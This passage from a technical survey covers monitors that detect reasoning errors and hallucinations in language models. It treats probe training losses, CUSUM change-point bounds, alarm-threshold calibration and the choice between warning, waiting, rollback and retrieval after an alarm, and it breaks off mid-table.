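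If every repair probability were fixed at zero, the score could never fall, as first-error labels like those of Jia and colleagues require. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) trains a reward that behaves similarly. In its printed examples, the reward drops at the first error and stays low afterwards. The paper criticises a competing method for giving high rewards after a fatal error. That criticism is fair if the error is fatal, but high rewards would be correct after step 6 of the pencil problem.

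### Learning repairs from final answers

Gan and colleagues train on labelled steps and on final answers. The target for the last error score is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Because each score depends on the one before, the answer also affects the probabilities at earlier steps. Their equations imply that its influence on step t is proportional to the product of (1 − α − β) over all later steps.

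For step 3 of the pencil problem, that product is 0.06, whereas it would be 0.70 if step 6 were an ordinary step. So once the monitor detects the correction, training on the right answer does very little to push it towards scoring the error at step 3 as sound. This is an advantage over methods that treat a right answer as evidence that every prefix was sound.

The monitor must first learn to recognise corrections, but its training data provides little direct evidence of them. The step labels are a 20% sample of PRM800K, whose annotators stopped at the first error, so no steps after an error are labelled. The monitor therefore has to learn repair almost entirely from the final answers. When a chain contains an apparent error but reaches the correct answer, training can reduce the loss by lowering the break probability at the error or by raising the repair probability at any later step. The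 final answer doesn't show which step, if any, repaired the error, so a lucky guess could train the monitor to detect a repair that never happened. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by taking their final answers from AceMath-RM, a dataset filtered with a language model judge to keep only high-confidence examples.

Labels that continue past the first error, like those of Lu and colleagues or Yang and colleagues, would mark the repairs in the monitor's training data. Using these labels to train a monitor with separate break and repair probabilities seems a natural next experiment.

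In published tests using beam search, where a system keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions as the model writes, the method improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 5.6% on average. These results are encouraging but indirect, because a reward model can rank solutions well even if its score falls a few steps late.

### Detecting an error anywhere in a span

Invented names and dates need a different loss. Obeso and colleagues label whole spans of text as false, although the false part may be much shorter. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy would still penalise the probe for giving "born" a low score. They therefore combine the token loss with a *span-maximum loss*, which looks only at the highest score in each span:

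loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × Σ cross-entropy(y_s, highest score in span s)

Suppose the probe scores the phrase's four tokens 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is false, the total cross-entropy loss over the four tokens is 6.3, but the span-maximum loss is only 0.11. If the date is correct, the span-maximum loss is 2.3. A low span-maximum loss therefore requires only one high score in a false span, but low scores on every token of a supported one.

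During training, ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. The token loss gives the probe a steady signal at first, and the span-maximum loss later concentrates the probe's scores on the most informative tokens. Most tokens lie outside any name or date, so the token loss weights tokens within names and dates ten times as heavily.

The span-maximum loss doesn't reward early detection, because a high score on the last token counts as much as one on the first. For a date, the delay is only a few tokens. For the golf puzzle, where the prefix labels mark steps 24 to 50 as wrong, treating the whole stretch as one span would make an alarm at step 50 as good as one at step 24. A developer using this loss on reasoning should apply it within single steps.

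It also does not teach the probe to recognise a recovery. The token loss uses the label 0 for ordinary text after an invented name, whether or not the model withdraws the name. The probe's score can fall, but this only shows that the name has ended.

Obeso and colleagues don't report how much the span-maximum loss adds. Liang and Wang tested something similar, a weighted average that favours the highest-scoring tokens in the span. They combined it with three other losses and removed each in turn:

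| Loss removed | Fall in AUC | Fall in recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss on tokens (cross-entropy that gives hard cases more weight) | 0.372 | 0.441 |
| Penalty for high scores on too many tokens | 0.057 | 0.139 |
| Penalty for changing the language model's predictions | 0.023 | 0.055 |
| Span loss | 0.013 | 0.171 |

The span loss hardly affects AUC, but without it the probe catches many fewer hallucinations at a low false-positive rate, where a monitor would normally operate. The third row calls for some caution because Liang and Wang describe the language model as frozen, and a penalty for changing a frozen model's predictions should have no effect. Either they allowed some changes to the model in this test, or differences of about 0.02 in AUC and 0.06 in recall can arise by chance. The span loss's effect on recall is about three times as large as that recall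 difference, so it is probably not due to chance.

### Whether early alarms need a special loss

A theoretical argument suggests that ordinary cross-entropy is enough for early detection. CUSUM, the classical method for detecting a change quickly, keeps a running total of the evidence. At each token it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the observed features are in hallucinated text divided by how likely they are in sound text. The total rises with evidence of hallucination, falls with evidence against it and never goes below zero. When the ratio is exact, no other method has a shorter average delay for the same rate of false alarms, at least when false alarms are very rare.

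Itkin points out that the score that minimises cross-entropy on token labels is this same log ratio. A network that reads the tokens in order and has enough data and capacity should therefore approach the best possible detector without any special reward for speed. In practice, Itkin's network extracted less than a quarter of the information its features held for separating hallucinated from sound text, and rescaling its scores couldn't recover the rest. Most of its speed advantage over a simple linear detector came from judging individual tokens better, and only about a quarter from accumulating evidence over time. A team that wants earlier alarms may therefore gain more from better features than from a new loss.

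The argument covers only the first onset of hallucination in a generation. The running total can fall, but only because some tokens in a hallucinated passage look sound and some in a sound passage look hallucinated. For a monitor of reasoning, recovery is a second change, from hallucinated back to sound, and detecting it quickly requires training examples in which the model actually corrects the error.

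## Setting the alarm threshold

To set a monitor's alarm threshold, a team has to decide how many false alarms it can accept in return for catching errors sooner. It also has to decide whether to count false alarms per token or per answer, and whether an alarm counts as false if the model later corrects the error.

### The shortest possible delay

Itkin treats the onset of a hallucination as a change point, the moment when a stream of data starts to follow a different pattern. Change-point theory, which engineers also use in quality control, suits hallucinations because they are rare but tend to last. In RAGTruth, only 0.4% of sound tokens are followed by a hallucinated one, but 90.7% of hallucinated tokens are followed by another.

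Two averages describe a detector's performance. The first, the mean run length to a false alarm (γ), is the average number of sound tokens the detector reads before a false alarm. A γ of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The second, the expected delay, is the average detection delay. Raising the threshold normally increases both.

As a formula, the running total S in CUSUM (the cumulative-sum rule) is

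S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

x_t stands for the features of token t, p₁ for their likelihood in hallucinated text and p₀ for their likelihood in sound text. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose h is 4.6 and six tokens contribute −0.8, −0.5, 1.5, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.6. S is then 0, 0, 1.5, 3.6, 3.3 and 4.9, so the alarm goes off at the sixth token. If the hallucination began at the third, the delay is three tokens. Without the floor at zero, a long sound passage would push S far below zero, and later evidence of hallucination would have to bring it back to zero before it could rise towards h.

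Lorden's bound, a classical result, limits how fast any such detector can be:

expected delay ≥ ln γ / D

D is the average evidence that one hallucinated token supplies, measured as the average log ratio in the formula for S. A detector that allows only one false alarm in γ tokens has to gather about ln γ of evidence before it fires. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, so for γ = 100 the bound is

ln(100) / 3.5 = 4.6 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens

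The bound depends on the logarithm of γ, so in theory it rises slowly as the limit on false alarms gets stricter. Allowing one false alarm in 10,000 tokens instead of one in 100 only doubles the bound, to 2.6 tokens.

The 1.3-token bound is approximate. The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare, and a different estimate of D gives 1.6 tokens. The formula also treats each token's features as independent evidence, although several of them carry over from one token to the next, so Itkin considers the bound optimistic.

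### How close real detectors come

Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers averaging about 120 tokens, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The detectors read 33 features of each token, including text statistics and the generator's token probabilities, but no activations. These are the results at one false alarm per 100 sound tokens:

| Detector | Delay for caught onsets (tokens) | Onsets caught |
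|---|---|---|
| Linear, judges each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear, judges each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its score | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM total | 11.5 | 24% |

The fastest detector took an average of 11.5 tokens, about nine times the bound, and that average covers only the 24% of onsets it caught. Itkin also reports a delay that counts all the tokens left in the answer for each miss, which comes to 56 to 66 tokens. For example, if the missed onsets had 75 tokens left on average, the fastest detector's delay would be 0.24 × 11.5 + 0.76 × 75, or about 60 tokens.

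Some of these misses are alarms that came too early, since Itkin counts any alarm before the onset as a miss. This probably explains why the CUSUM network caught more onsets (19%, 24% and 32%) as the limit tightened from one false alarm per 50 tokens to one per 100 and one per 200. A higher threshold normally catches fewer onsets, but here it presumably prevented many premature alarms.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) compares its monitors with alarms raised at random, and the same comparison is useful here. If a hallucination starts at token 50 of an answer and 75 tokens follow, a detector that fired at random once per 100 tokens would catch the onset about 33% of the time, with an average delay of 33 tokens, or 61 tokens with misses included. This is only a rough guide because real answers vary in length, but the linear detector hardly beats the random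 one. The CUSUM network is clearly faster than chance when it catches an onset, but its average delay with misses included is close to that of random alarms.

Itkin tried two ways to shorten the delay. The first was to have the generator answer each prompt five more times and add features that scored each token by how strongly the new answers contradicted its sentence. Itkin estimated that these scores contained a good deal of extra information, but the delay, counting misses, went from 51.3 to 52.6 tokens, a difference within the noise.

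The second added a penalty to the training loss for scores that varied widely on sound text. The evidence a detector can use from each token is roughly

2m² / σ²

where m is half the gap between the average scores of hallucinated and sound tokens, and σ is the spread of the scores on sound text. The penalty reduced σ but reduced m in proportion, so the ratio stayed the same. The delay barely moved, from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens.

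Both experiments used the same kind of detector, and Itkin suggests that activations might separate the two kinds of text better. All the results come from a single corpus and cover only the first onset in each answer. Itkin doesn't address how a detector should restart after a hallucinated span ends, which a monitor must do if the model continues after an alarm.

### From tokens to whole answers

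A false-alarm rate of 1% per token sounds strict, but an answer of 120 tokens gives the detector 120 chances to raise a false alarm. If the alarms were independent, the share of clean answers with at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 70%

The true share depends on how the alarms cluster. Gao (2026) shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, without assuming independence, a rate of p at each of n opportunities puts the share between p and np, capped at 100%. Here, the range is 1% to 100%. Scores on neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated in Itkin's data (0.94), so false alarms may be concentrated in fewer answers than the 70% implies.

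If false alarms were independent, limiting them to 5% of clean answers would require no more than about one per 2,300 tokens, and limiting them to 1% would require one per 12,000. Itkin measured delays only at rates of one per 50, 100 and 200 tokens, so the delay in practice at these lower rates is unknown.

Reasoning models write long chains, which give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. At one false alarm per 2,300 tokens, a monitor would flag 5% of sound 120-token answers but about 58% of sound 2,000-token chains. A team should therefore set its false-alarm limit per answer or per chain, using text as long as the monitor will see in practice.

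### When the false passage ends before the alarm

If a hallucinated token has a 90.7% chance of leading to another, the average hallucinated span lasts

1 / (1 − 0.907) ≈ 11 tokens

The fastest detector's average delay is 11.5 tokens, so the typical false passage ends before it raises an alarm. Under this simple model, only about a third of false passages last 12 tokens or more.

A hallucination span in RAGTruth ends where the false text ends, even if the model never corrects it. If a model wrongly says that a university is in Rotterdam and then correctly gives its number of students, the labels return to "sound" after "Rotterdam", but the false location is still in the answer, so a late alarm can still warn the reader about it. A team therefore can't use the end of a span as an example of recovery, or the average span length to estimate how quickly models correct themselves.

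In Itkin's results, an alarm 60 tokens after the onset of a hallucination counts as a catch, even if something in a later, correct passage triggered it. To learn whether the detector recognised the false claim, a team would have to check which text each alarm points to.

### Calibrating a threshold on finished solutions

Schirmer and colleagues control false alarms per solution. In their mathematics experiment, the alarm goes off at the first step whose reward-model score falls below a threshold λ. They choose λ using a calibration set of finished solutions:

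1. Mark each solution by whether its final answer is right, and keep the right ones.
2. Find the lowest step score in each of them. A threshold above that score would flag the solution.
3. Choose the highest λ that keeps false alarms within the limit ε.

The simpler of their two methods chooses the highest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × (share of right solutions flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With n = 99 correct solutions and a 10% limit on false alarms, a threshold of λ may result in false alarms on at most nine of them. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the small sample by counting the next correct solution as a false alarm.

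This method controls the false-alarm rate on average. If many teams each calibrated on their own 99 solutions, their true false-alarm rates would average at most 10%, but close to half of the teams would have a rate above 10%, usually by a few points. A team calibrates only once and can't tell whether its own rate is above 10%.

The second method controls the rate with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, no more than one team in 20 would have a true rate above 10%. This requires a more cautious threshold, which in this example may flag only three of the 99 right solutions instead of nine. With that threshold, the monitor also misses more wrong solutions.

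This kind of guarantee also needs a minimum amount of data. To limit false alarms to α with confidence 1 − δ, Gao gives the minimum number of independent sound examples as

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that a threshold flags at most 5% of sound examples takes at least 59 sound examples. If a threshold flagged more than 5% of sound examples, the chance of it flagging none of the 59 would be below 5%. With fewer examples, no finite threshold can meet the guarantee. A model that solves only 26% of its problems, like the weaker one in the experiment, needs about 227 attempts to produce 59 correct solutions.

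### What the guarantees leave out

Both guarantees assume that the monitored text is the same kind as the calibration text. In one of Gao's tests, on software agents exposed to malicious instructions, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. A change in the text can also lower the rate. De Negri and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on detectors of repetitive text, and the rate fell below 1% on new sources of prompts, though some of the detectors also raised the alarm later.

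The guarantees also hold only on average over all problems. A monitor could raise false alarms on 2% of algebra solutions and 30% of geometry solutions and still average less than 10%.

Even with a fixed limit on the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the model is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. At a 10% false-alarm rate, 1,000 of its solutions would produce 90 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught all 100 wrong solutions, nearly half of its alarms would be false. The weaker model, Mistral-7B, got 740 of 1,000 problems wrong, so the same false-alarm rate would produce only 26 false alarms.

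A team that worries more about missed errors than false alarms can instead calibrate on solutions with wrong answers and choose the lowest λ that leaves few enough of them unflagged. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the signal separates correct solutions from wrong ones.

### Accumulating evidence step by step

The single threshold judges each step's score without combining it with earlier ones. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, instead use a sequential test, which weighs all the scores so far and remains valid however often the monitor checks. Its statistic is a ratio:

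M_t = (likelihood of the scores so far if the answer will be wrong) / (likelihood if it will be right)

Nobody knows these likelihoods exactly, so e-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step to estimate g, the probability of a right answer given the scores so far. If π is the overall share of right answers, then

M_t = ((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π))

Suppose π is 0.6. Before any evidence, g is also 0.6 and M is 1. If g falls to 0.2, M rises to 6, and if g falls to 0.12, M reaches 11.

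With an exact ratio, a threshold of 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, however long the solution is. For a correct solution, M behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. The gambler's average wealth stays at £1, so the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most 10%. In the same way, a threshold of 10 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

Because e-valuator estimates the ratio, this guarantee can fail. In the mathematics experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, the version with the 1/α threshold exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B's solutions. A second version finds the highest M that each correct solution in a separate calibration set reaches, then sets a threshold that, with a chosen level of confidence, few correct solutions will exceed. That version stayed within its limits, as did both single-threshold methods.

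The evidence is mixed on which method flags wrong solutions soonest. On the MATH dataset, with false alarms limited to 30%, Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator flagged them after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold raised the alarm about halfway through a solution, while the e-valuator monitors flagged more wrong solutions but did so much later. The two teams used different reward models and measured delay differently.

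The second result may also partly reflect which solutions each monitor caught. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over wrong solutions that the monitor flagged. A monitor that catches additional errors near the end of a solution therefore has a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the others. They also measure the delay from the start of the solution, not from the error, so an alarm at the halfway point could come immediately after the error or long after it.

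### When a corrected error counts as a false alarm

In Itkin's setting, an alarm at step 3 of the pencil problem counts as a correct detection with no delay. In Schirmer and colleagues' setting and in e-valuator, it counts as a false alarm, because the final answer is right and a later correction can't cancel the alarm.

Final-answer labels therefore affect the threshold as well as the reported error rate, and they make the monitor less sensitive to errors as the model gets better at correcting itself. Suppose 20 of the 99 right solutions in the calibration set contain an obvious error that the model later corrects. A perfect step detector would flag all 20, but the 10% limit allows only nine. Calibration has to move the threshold until at least 11 of these real errors go unflagged, and equally obvious errors in wrong solutions will then go unflagged too.

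That may suit a monitor that ends the generation, but not one that warns readers about false statements.

A team that wants warnings can use the same calibration method with prefix labels that can return to "sound" after a correction. It could count a chain as a false alarm if any step with a sound prefix scores beyond the threshold. An alarm at step 3, 4 or 5 of the pencil problem would then be correct, and one at step 7 would be false. With enough labelled chains, the team could limit the share of chains in which the monitor flags sound reasoning.

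### Latched, withdrawable and delayed alarms

From here on, a high score means that an error is likely. Besides setting the threshold, the team has to decide whether one high score is enough to raise an alarm and whether a later low score can cancel it.

| Rule | Extra delay before the alarm | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Latched, one high score | None | Stays on |
| Withdrawable, one threshold | None | Clears when the score falls below the threshold |
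| Withdrawable, two thresholds | None if the upper threshold stays the same | Clears when the score falls below the lower threshold |
| m high scores in a row | m − 1 tokens or steps at the same threshold | Never comes on if the correction comes soon enough |

**Latched alarms**, which stay on once triggered, suit monitors that end the generation, because no later text could cancel the alarm. If the model continues, a single misleading score leaves the whole chain flagged, and longer chains are more likely to contain such a score.

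**Withdrawable alarms** need a score that falls after a correction, such as the prefix score of Lu and colleagues. Allowing withdrawal doesn't delay the alarm when a hallucination starts, but if the score falls slowly, the alarm stays on after the model has corrected itself, as in the chain about Descartes.

A score that hovers around the threshold can switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025), which concerns industrial monitoring, describes using two thresholds to prevent this. The alarm comes on above the higher one and clears only below the lower one. If the scores run 0.55, 0.45, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.20, a single threshold of 0.5 triggers two separate alarms. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 trigger only one, which clears at the fifth score. However, some alarms will stay on longer after the model has recovered.

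The guarantees described above count any alarm raised at any point, so a false alarm still counts if it is later withdrawn. For hidden reasoning, a team may care only whether the alarm is still on when the answer is ready. It can then calibrate the threshold using the alarm's state at the last step of each chain with a right answer. That guarantee wouldn't cover anything the monitor did earlier, such as interrupting the model.

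**Rules that require several high scores in a row** give the model time to correct itself. In the pencil problem, an accurate prefix score is high at steps 3, 4 and 5, so the alarm goes off at step 4 if the rule requires two high scores, at step 5 if it requires three, and never if it requires four. A step score would be high only at step 3, where the error is introduced, so even a two-score rule would miss it.

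A team can choose m from its own recovery measurements. In the earlier example of 200 errors, the model recovered from 60 within three steps. Requiring four high scores in a row (m = 4) would avoid an alarm on those 60 but delay the alarm by three steps on most of the others.

Requiring m high scores in a row can delay the alarm by fewer than m − 1 tokens. The requirement filters out isolated spikes, which allows a lower threshold without more false alarms, and each run then starts earlier. De Negri and colleagues measured this for repetition loops, recalibrating the threshold each time to flag at most 5% of healthy responses. For three probes on Mistral-7B, requiring 16 high scores in a row instead of one delayed the median alarm by two to four tokens rather than 15, and requiring 64 delayed it by 6 to 36 tokens rather than 63.

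Those loops continued until the response reached its length limit, so a long run of high scores was easy to find. Hallucinated spans are much shorter. Under Itkin's model, about 18% last fewer than three tokens and 77% fewer than 16. If the score is high only within the span, a rule that needs 16 high scores in a row would miss about three-quarters of hallucinations, however low the threshold. A token-level monitor for invented names can therefore wait for two or three tokens at most. A prefix score for reasoning should stay high until the model corrects the error, so a monitor that uses one can wait for several steps.

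## Choosing what happens after an alarm

Once the monitor has raised an alarm, the system has to respond. The possible responses range from writing a line in a log to ending the generation. Here they are in order of force:

| Response | What the system does | Can the model still correct itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs the alarm and changes nothing | Yes |
| Warn | Marks the passage for the reader | Yes |
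| Wait | Lets the model continue, but holds back the answer or any action until the alarm clears or a time limit passes | Yes, up to the limit |
| Prompt a check | Adds a request to re-examine the flagged step | Yes, with help |
| Retrieve evidence | Searches for sources and adds them to the model's input | Often not, because many systems delete the flagged text first |
| Roll back | Deletes recent text and has the model write it again | No, but it gets another attempt |
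| Abstain | Tells the user that it can't give a reliable answer | No |
| Stop | Ends the generation without an answer | No |

A restart is a rollback to the very beginning.

The response also has to suit the error. Yu and colleagues point out that an anomaly in a model's activations can't supply a missing fact, and that a factual dispute may need a source while an arithmetic one may need recalculation. If a model doesn't know who designed a bridge, rolling back will probably produce another invented name. If it has written that 14 × 2 is 24, a second attempt will probably help, but a search engine won't be much use.

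A repair also has to correct everything the error affected. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. At step 3 it gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, and its final answer is 27 instead of 3. The error at step 3 alone would have led to 21, so the model must have made at least one more mistake. Editing only step 3 might therefore not be enough, because it leaves the later steps as they are. Rolling back to step 3 makes the model redo them.

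### Whether to wait or restart

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 10, a restart costs 1, and a restarted attempt fails 30% of the time. Restarting then has an expected cost of

1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4

If f is the probability that the present attempt will fail, waiting costs 10f. Restarting therefore pays only if f is above 40%.

To estimate f, the team needs to know how many alarms are correct, how often attempts fail after a false alarm, and r, the probability that the model will correct a real error and finish well. If 80% of alarms are correct and 10% of the attempts with false alarms fail anyway, then

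f = 0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × 0.1

When the recovery rate r is 45%, f is 46% and waiting has a loss of 4.6, so restarting is better. When r is 60%, f is 34% and waiting has a loss of 3.4, so the system should let the model continue. The two options have equal loss when r is 52.5%.

The choice depends on the monitor as well as the model. If only 60% of alarms were correct, a recovery rate of 45% would give an f of 37%, and waiting would be better even though the model was no better at correcting itself. The team also needs a fairly precise estimate of r. An estimate of 45% from a sample of 200 errors would have a 95% range of about 38% to 52%, which only just supports restarting. With a sample of 50, the range would be about 31% to 59%, which is too wide to choose between restarting and waiting.

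The failure rate for restarts should be measured on problems where the monitor raised an alarm, since those are probably harder than average. If restarts fail on half of these problems, restarting has an expected loss of 6 and is worthwhile only when f is above 60%.

The team can also combine the two options by waiting a few steps and restarting only if the alarm is still on. Take 100 alarms, 80 of them correct, with a recovery rate of 45%. Suppose that the model corrects 24 of the 80 errors within three steps, that the false alarms also clear by then, and that the alarm stays on for the other 56. The system lets 44 attempts continue, of which two fail, and restarts 56. The total cost is

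2 × 10 + 56 × 4 = 244

| Policy | Expected cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Wait until the end | 4.6 |
| Restart at once | 4.0 |
| Wait three steps, then restart if the alarm is still on | 2.4 |

The combined policy takes much less compute because it keeps most of the sound attempts and still abandons most of the bad ones, although it also abandons 12 attempts that would have recovered later. But it needs a monitor whose score falls promptly after a correction. If the alarm couldn't clear, the system would restart all 100 attempts, three steps later than necessary.

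### When someone is reading the text

These calculations assume that nobody is harmed while the system waits, which is reasonable for hidden reasoning. If a user is reading along, an error that stays on the screen for three steps can do harm. Suppose each such error adds a loss of 2. Since 80% of the alarms are correct, the expected loss of the combined policy rises by 1.6 to about 4.0, the same as restarting at once. If the added loss per error is greater than 2, the system should act immediately.

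Acting immediately is also harder in visible text, because a rollback makes sentences disappear that the reader may already have copied.

One solution is to display the text slightly late. If a model writes a token every 30 milliseconds, holding back the latest 10 tokens delays the text by 0.3 seconds, and the system can delete any of those tokens before anyone sees them. Waiting three sentences of 20 tokens each for the model to correct itself would need a longer delay, about 1.8 seconds. Many users would probably accept that for a medical answer, but fewer would accept it in casual conversation.

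If the text has to appear at once, a warning is the mildest response that still protects the reader. The model can still correct itself, and the system can then replace the warning with a pointer to the corrected passage. Whether a warning is enough depends on the stakes. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for a writing error the user can easily reverse, whereas a dose recommendation made without the necessary patient information may call for a question to the user or review by a clinician.

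An outside team that can't see the reasoning can't roll back to a particular step or ask the model to check one, but it can still check the answer. In the remainder problem, calculating the answer from the question alone gives 3, so the team can block the answer 27 without knowing where the model went wrong.

Agents need extra care because, as Yu and colleagues note, correcting a record in an agent's memory doesn't repair the summaries or tool actions already based on it. An agent should therefore hold back purchases, messages and changes to its memory while an alarm is on, even if it keeps reasoning.

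### Asking the model to check itself

A request to check preserves all of the model's work, but it can also talk the model out of a correct answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, include results for Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated facts, Self-Refine had very different effects on three models:

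| Model | Accuracy without review (%) | Accuracy with Self-Refine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 78.1 |

On two other sets of factual questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points. Self-Refine also took more than five times as long per token as ordinary generation.

Self-Refine reviews every answer, so it gives the model many chances to spoil a good one. Asking for a check only after an alarm would leave most good answers alone, provided the monitor raised few false alarms. The wording of the request probably matters too. After a false alarm, "Step 3 is wrong" could lead the model to change a correct step, while "Check the multiplication in step 3" lets it confirm the result. When Min and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini where its errors were, it fixed only slightly more of its wrong solutions, so a neutral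 request may work almost as well after a correct alarm.

### Rolling back a few tokens

Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding (DSVD) checks a model's text as the model writes it and rewrites short passages. Guo and colleagues chose to check text after it appears because models recognise errors better than they predict them. On three sets of questions, a probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.68 when it read only the question, and between 0.76 and 0.87 when it also read the answer.

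To train the detector, they had each model answer questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions about people, places and things. In each wrong answer, they found the position at which the model gave the right answer its highest probability and labelled that token as the hallucination. The system then works as follows:

1. Probes on every layer of the model score each token for hallucination while the model predicts the next one.
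2. If any of the last 10 scores is above 0.5, the system deletes the last 10 tokens.
3. It produces five alternative continuations of 20 tokens each with beam search.
4. It ranks the alternatives by their probability, with a small adjustment in favour of those with low hallucination scores, and continues from the best one.

In one example, the model writes that Fullers Bridge is in New Zealand. The system removes the phrase, compares alternatives that include England and Australia, and continues with Australia, which is correct.

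The system clears its stored scores after each rollback, so it keeps the best alternative even if that also scores above 0.5. This avoids an endless loop of deletions but can leave an error in the text.

The main comparison is with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and nobody interrupts it. The first number in each cell is for greedy decoding and the second for DSVD:

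| Test (%) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthful × informative) | 31.9 → 48.4 | 49.7 → 52.3 | 28.4 → 28.9 |
| StrategyQA | 63.6 → 67.7 | 77.2 → 77.7 | 77.6 → 78.7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 59.8 → 61.8 | 65.1 → 66.4 | 72.0 → 72.7 |
| EntityQuestions | 29.3 → 30.7 | 36.6 → 37.1 | 26.1 → 26.9 |
| FActScore (supported facts in biographies) | 32.6 → 33.3 | 35.9 → 37.7 | 25.6 → 28.1 |

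DSVD improved all 15 results, which is good evidence that its rollbacks do more good than harm on this kind of text. But the 16.5-point gain for Llama-2 on TruthfulQA is exceptional. The others range from 0.5 to 4.1 points. (One of them is uncertain, because a second table gives Qwen's StrategyQA score without DSVD as 76.2% instead of 77.6%.)

DSVD adds a small delay. In tests on three Llama 3 models, it took 5% to 7% longer per token than greedy decoding when it made no rollbacks, and 19% to 21% longer when it made ten. The increase in computation may be larger than the increase in delay, because each rollback generates up to 100 candidate tokens to keep 20.

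A rollback must be longer than the detection delay, or the start of the error stays in the text. Guo and colleagues found that their detector usually marked hallucinations slightly late, so a 10-token rollback left some margin. The fastest of Itkin's detectors took 11.5 tokens on average, so the same rollback would often leave the false claim in place for the model to build on.

To restart a chain of thought in the right place, the system needs the step scores to find where the error began. Suppose a high prefix score triggers an alarm at step 5 of the pencil problem. Deleting only step 5 would leave the wrong total at step 3 and remove the fraction of a pencil that might have prompted the model to recheck its work.

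### Intervening before the error appears

A system can also try to steer the model away from errors before it writes them. *HalluCana* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. In the first, before generation begins, a classifier reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and the system declines to answer if the classifier predicts that the answer would contain too many false statements.

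The second stage works during generation, but only where the model's next-token entropy is high, such as before "Buckingham" in "Buckingham Palace". There, the system takes the three most probable next tokens and extends each into an eight-token draft without outputting it. A second classifier scores the drafts. The system discards any that score too low and chooses among the rest using both the model's probabilities and the classifier's scores. If it discards all three, it writes a full stop and continues.

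These private drafts are a compromise between acting early and waiting for evidence. The classifier can read most of a claim before judging it, as in DSVD, but the claim isn't yet part of the text.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 requests for biographies, using the model Falcon-7B. The share of supported facts rose from 25.4% with greedy decoding to 36.0%, but the system answered only 56.3% of the requests. Multiplying their averages gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 requests:

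| Method | Requests answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Tokens processed per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 390 | 1,130 | 7.8 |
| Beam search | 94 | 330 | 770 | 53.4 |
| First stage only (declining to answer) | 72 | 330 | 750 | 7.9 |
| Second stage only (private drafts) | 75 | 330 | 730 | 51.6 |
| Both stages | 56 | 290 | 520 | 47.1 |

The full system removes more than half of the unsupported facts and about a quarter of the supported ones. That may be a good trade-off for medical information, where a false statement can do more harm than a missing one, but it is a worse one for a general assistant.

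In the three middle rows, declining to answer, drafting ahead and ordinary beam search had similar effects when used separately, but declining took almost no extra computation. A team with limited computing power should therefore try declining, the first stage, before the second. Beam search alone raised Falcon's share of supported facts by 4.5 points, a larger gain than DSVD achieved for any model, and Guo and colleagues did not include beam search as a separate baseline. Some of DSVD's improvement may therefore come from considering several continuations and not from detecting errors.

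Li and colleagues report that HalluCana improves quality by up to 2.5 times, but their quality index gives no value to a response with 20% of its facts supported. Greedy decoding, at 25.4%, is only slightly above that point, so even a moderate improvement produces a large ratio. They also report that HalluCana uses over six times less compute than SelfCheckGPT, which detects hallucinations by generating several extra answers. However, HalluCana processes about six times more tokens for each fact than the model would if left to continue undisturbed.

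### Retrieving evidence after an alarm

Searching for sources can give the model information it lacks, which neither a rollback nor a request to check can do. *Mitigating Entity-Level Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, DRAD. It raises an alarm when the model writes a name, date or other entity with low probability or high entropy. DRAD then cuts the text at the start of the entity and searches Wikipedia using the words around it, leaving out the entity itself because a false name could bring up the wrong pages. The model continues from the cut with the top three passages in its input.

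Su and colleagues compared DRAD with other rules for when to search, and with no search at all, on an older model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series:

| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA (exact match, %) | NQ (F1, %) | StrategyQA (accuracy, %) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
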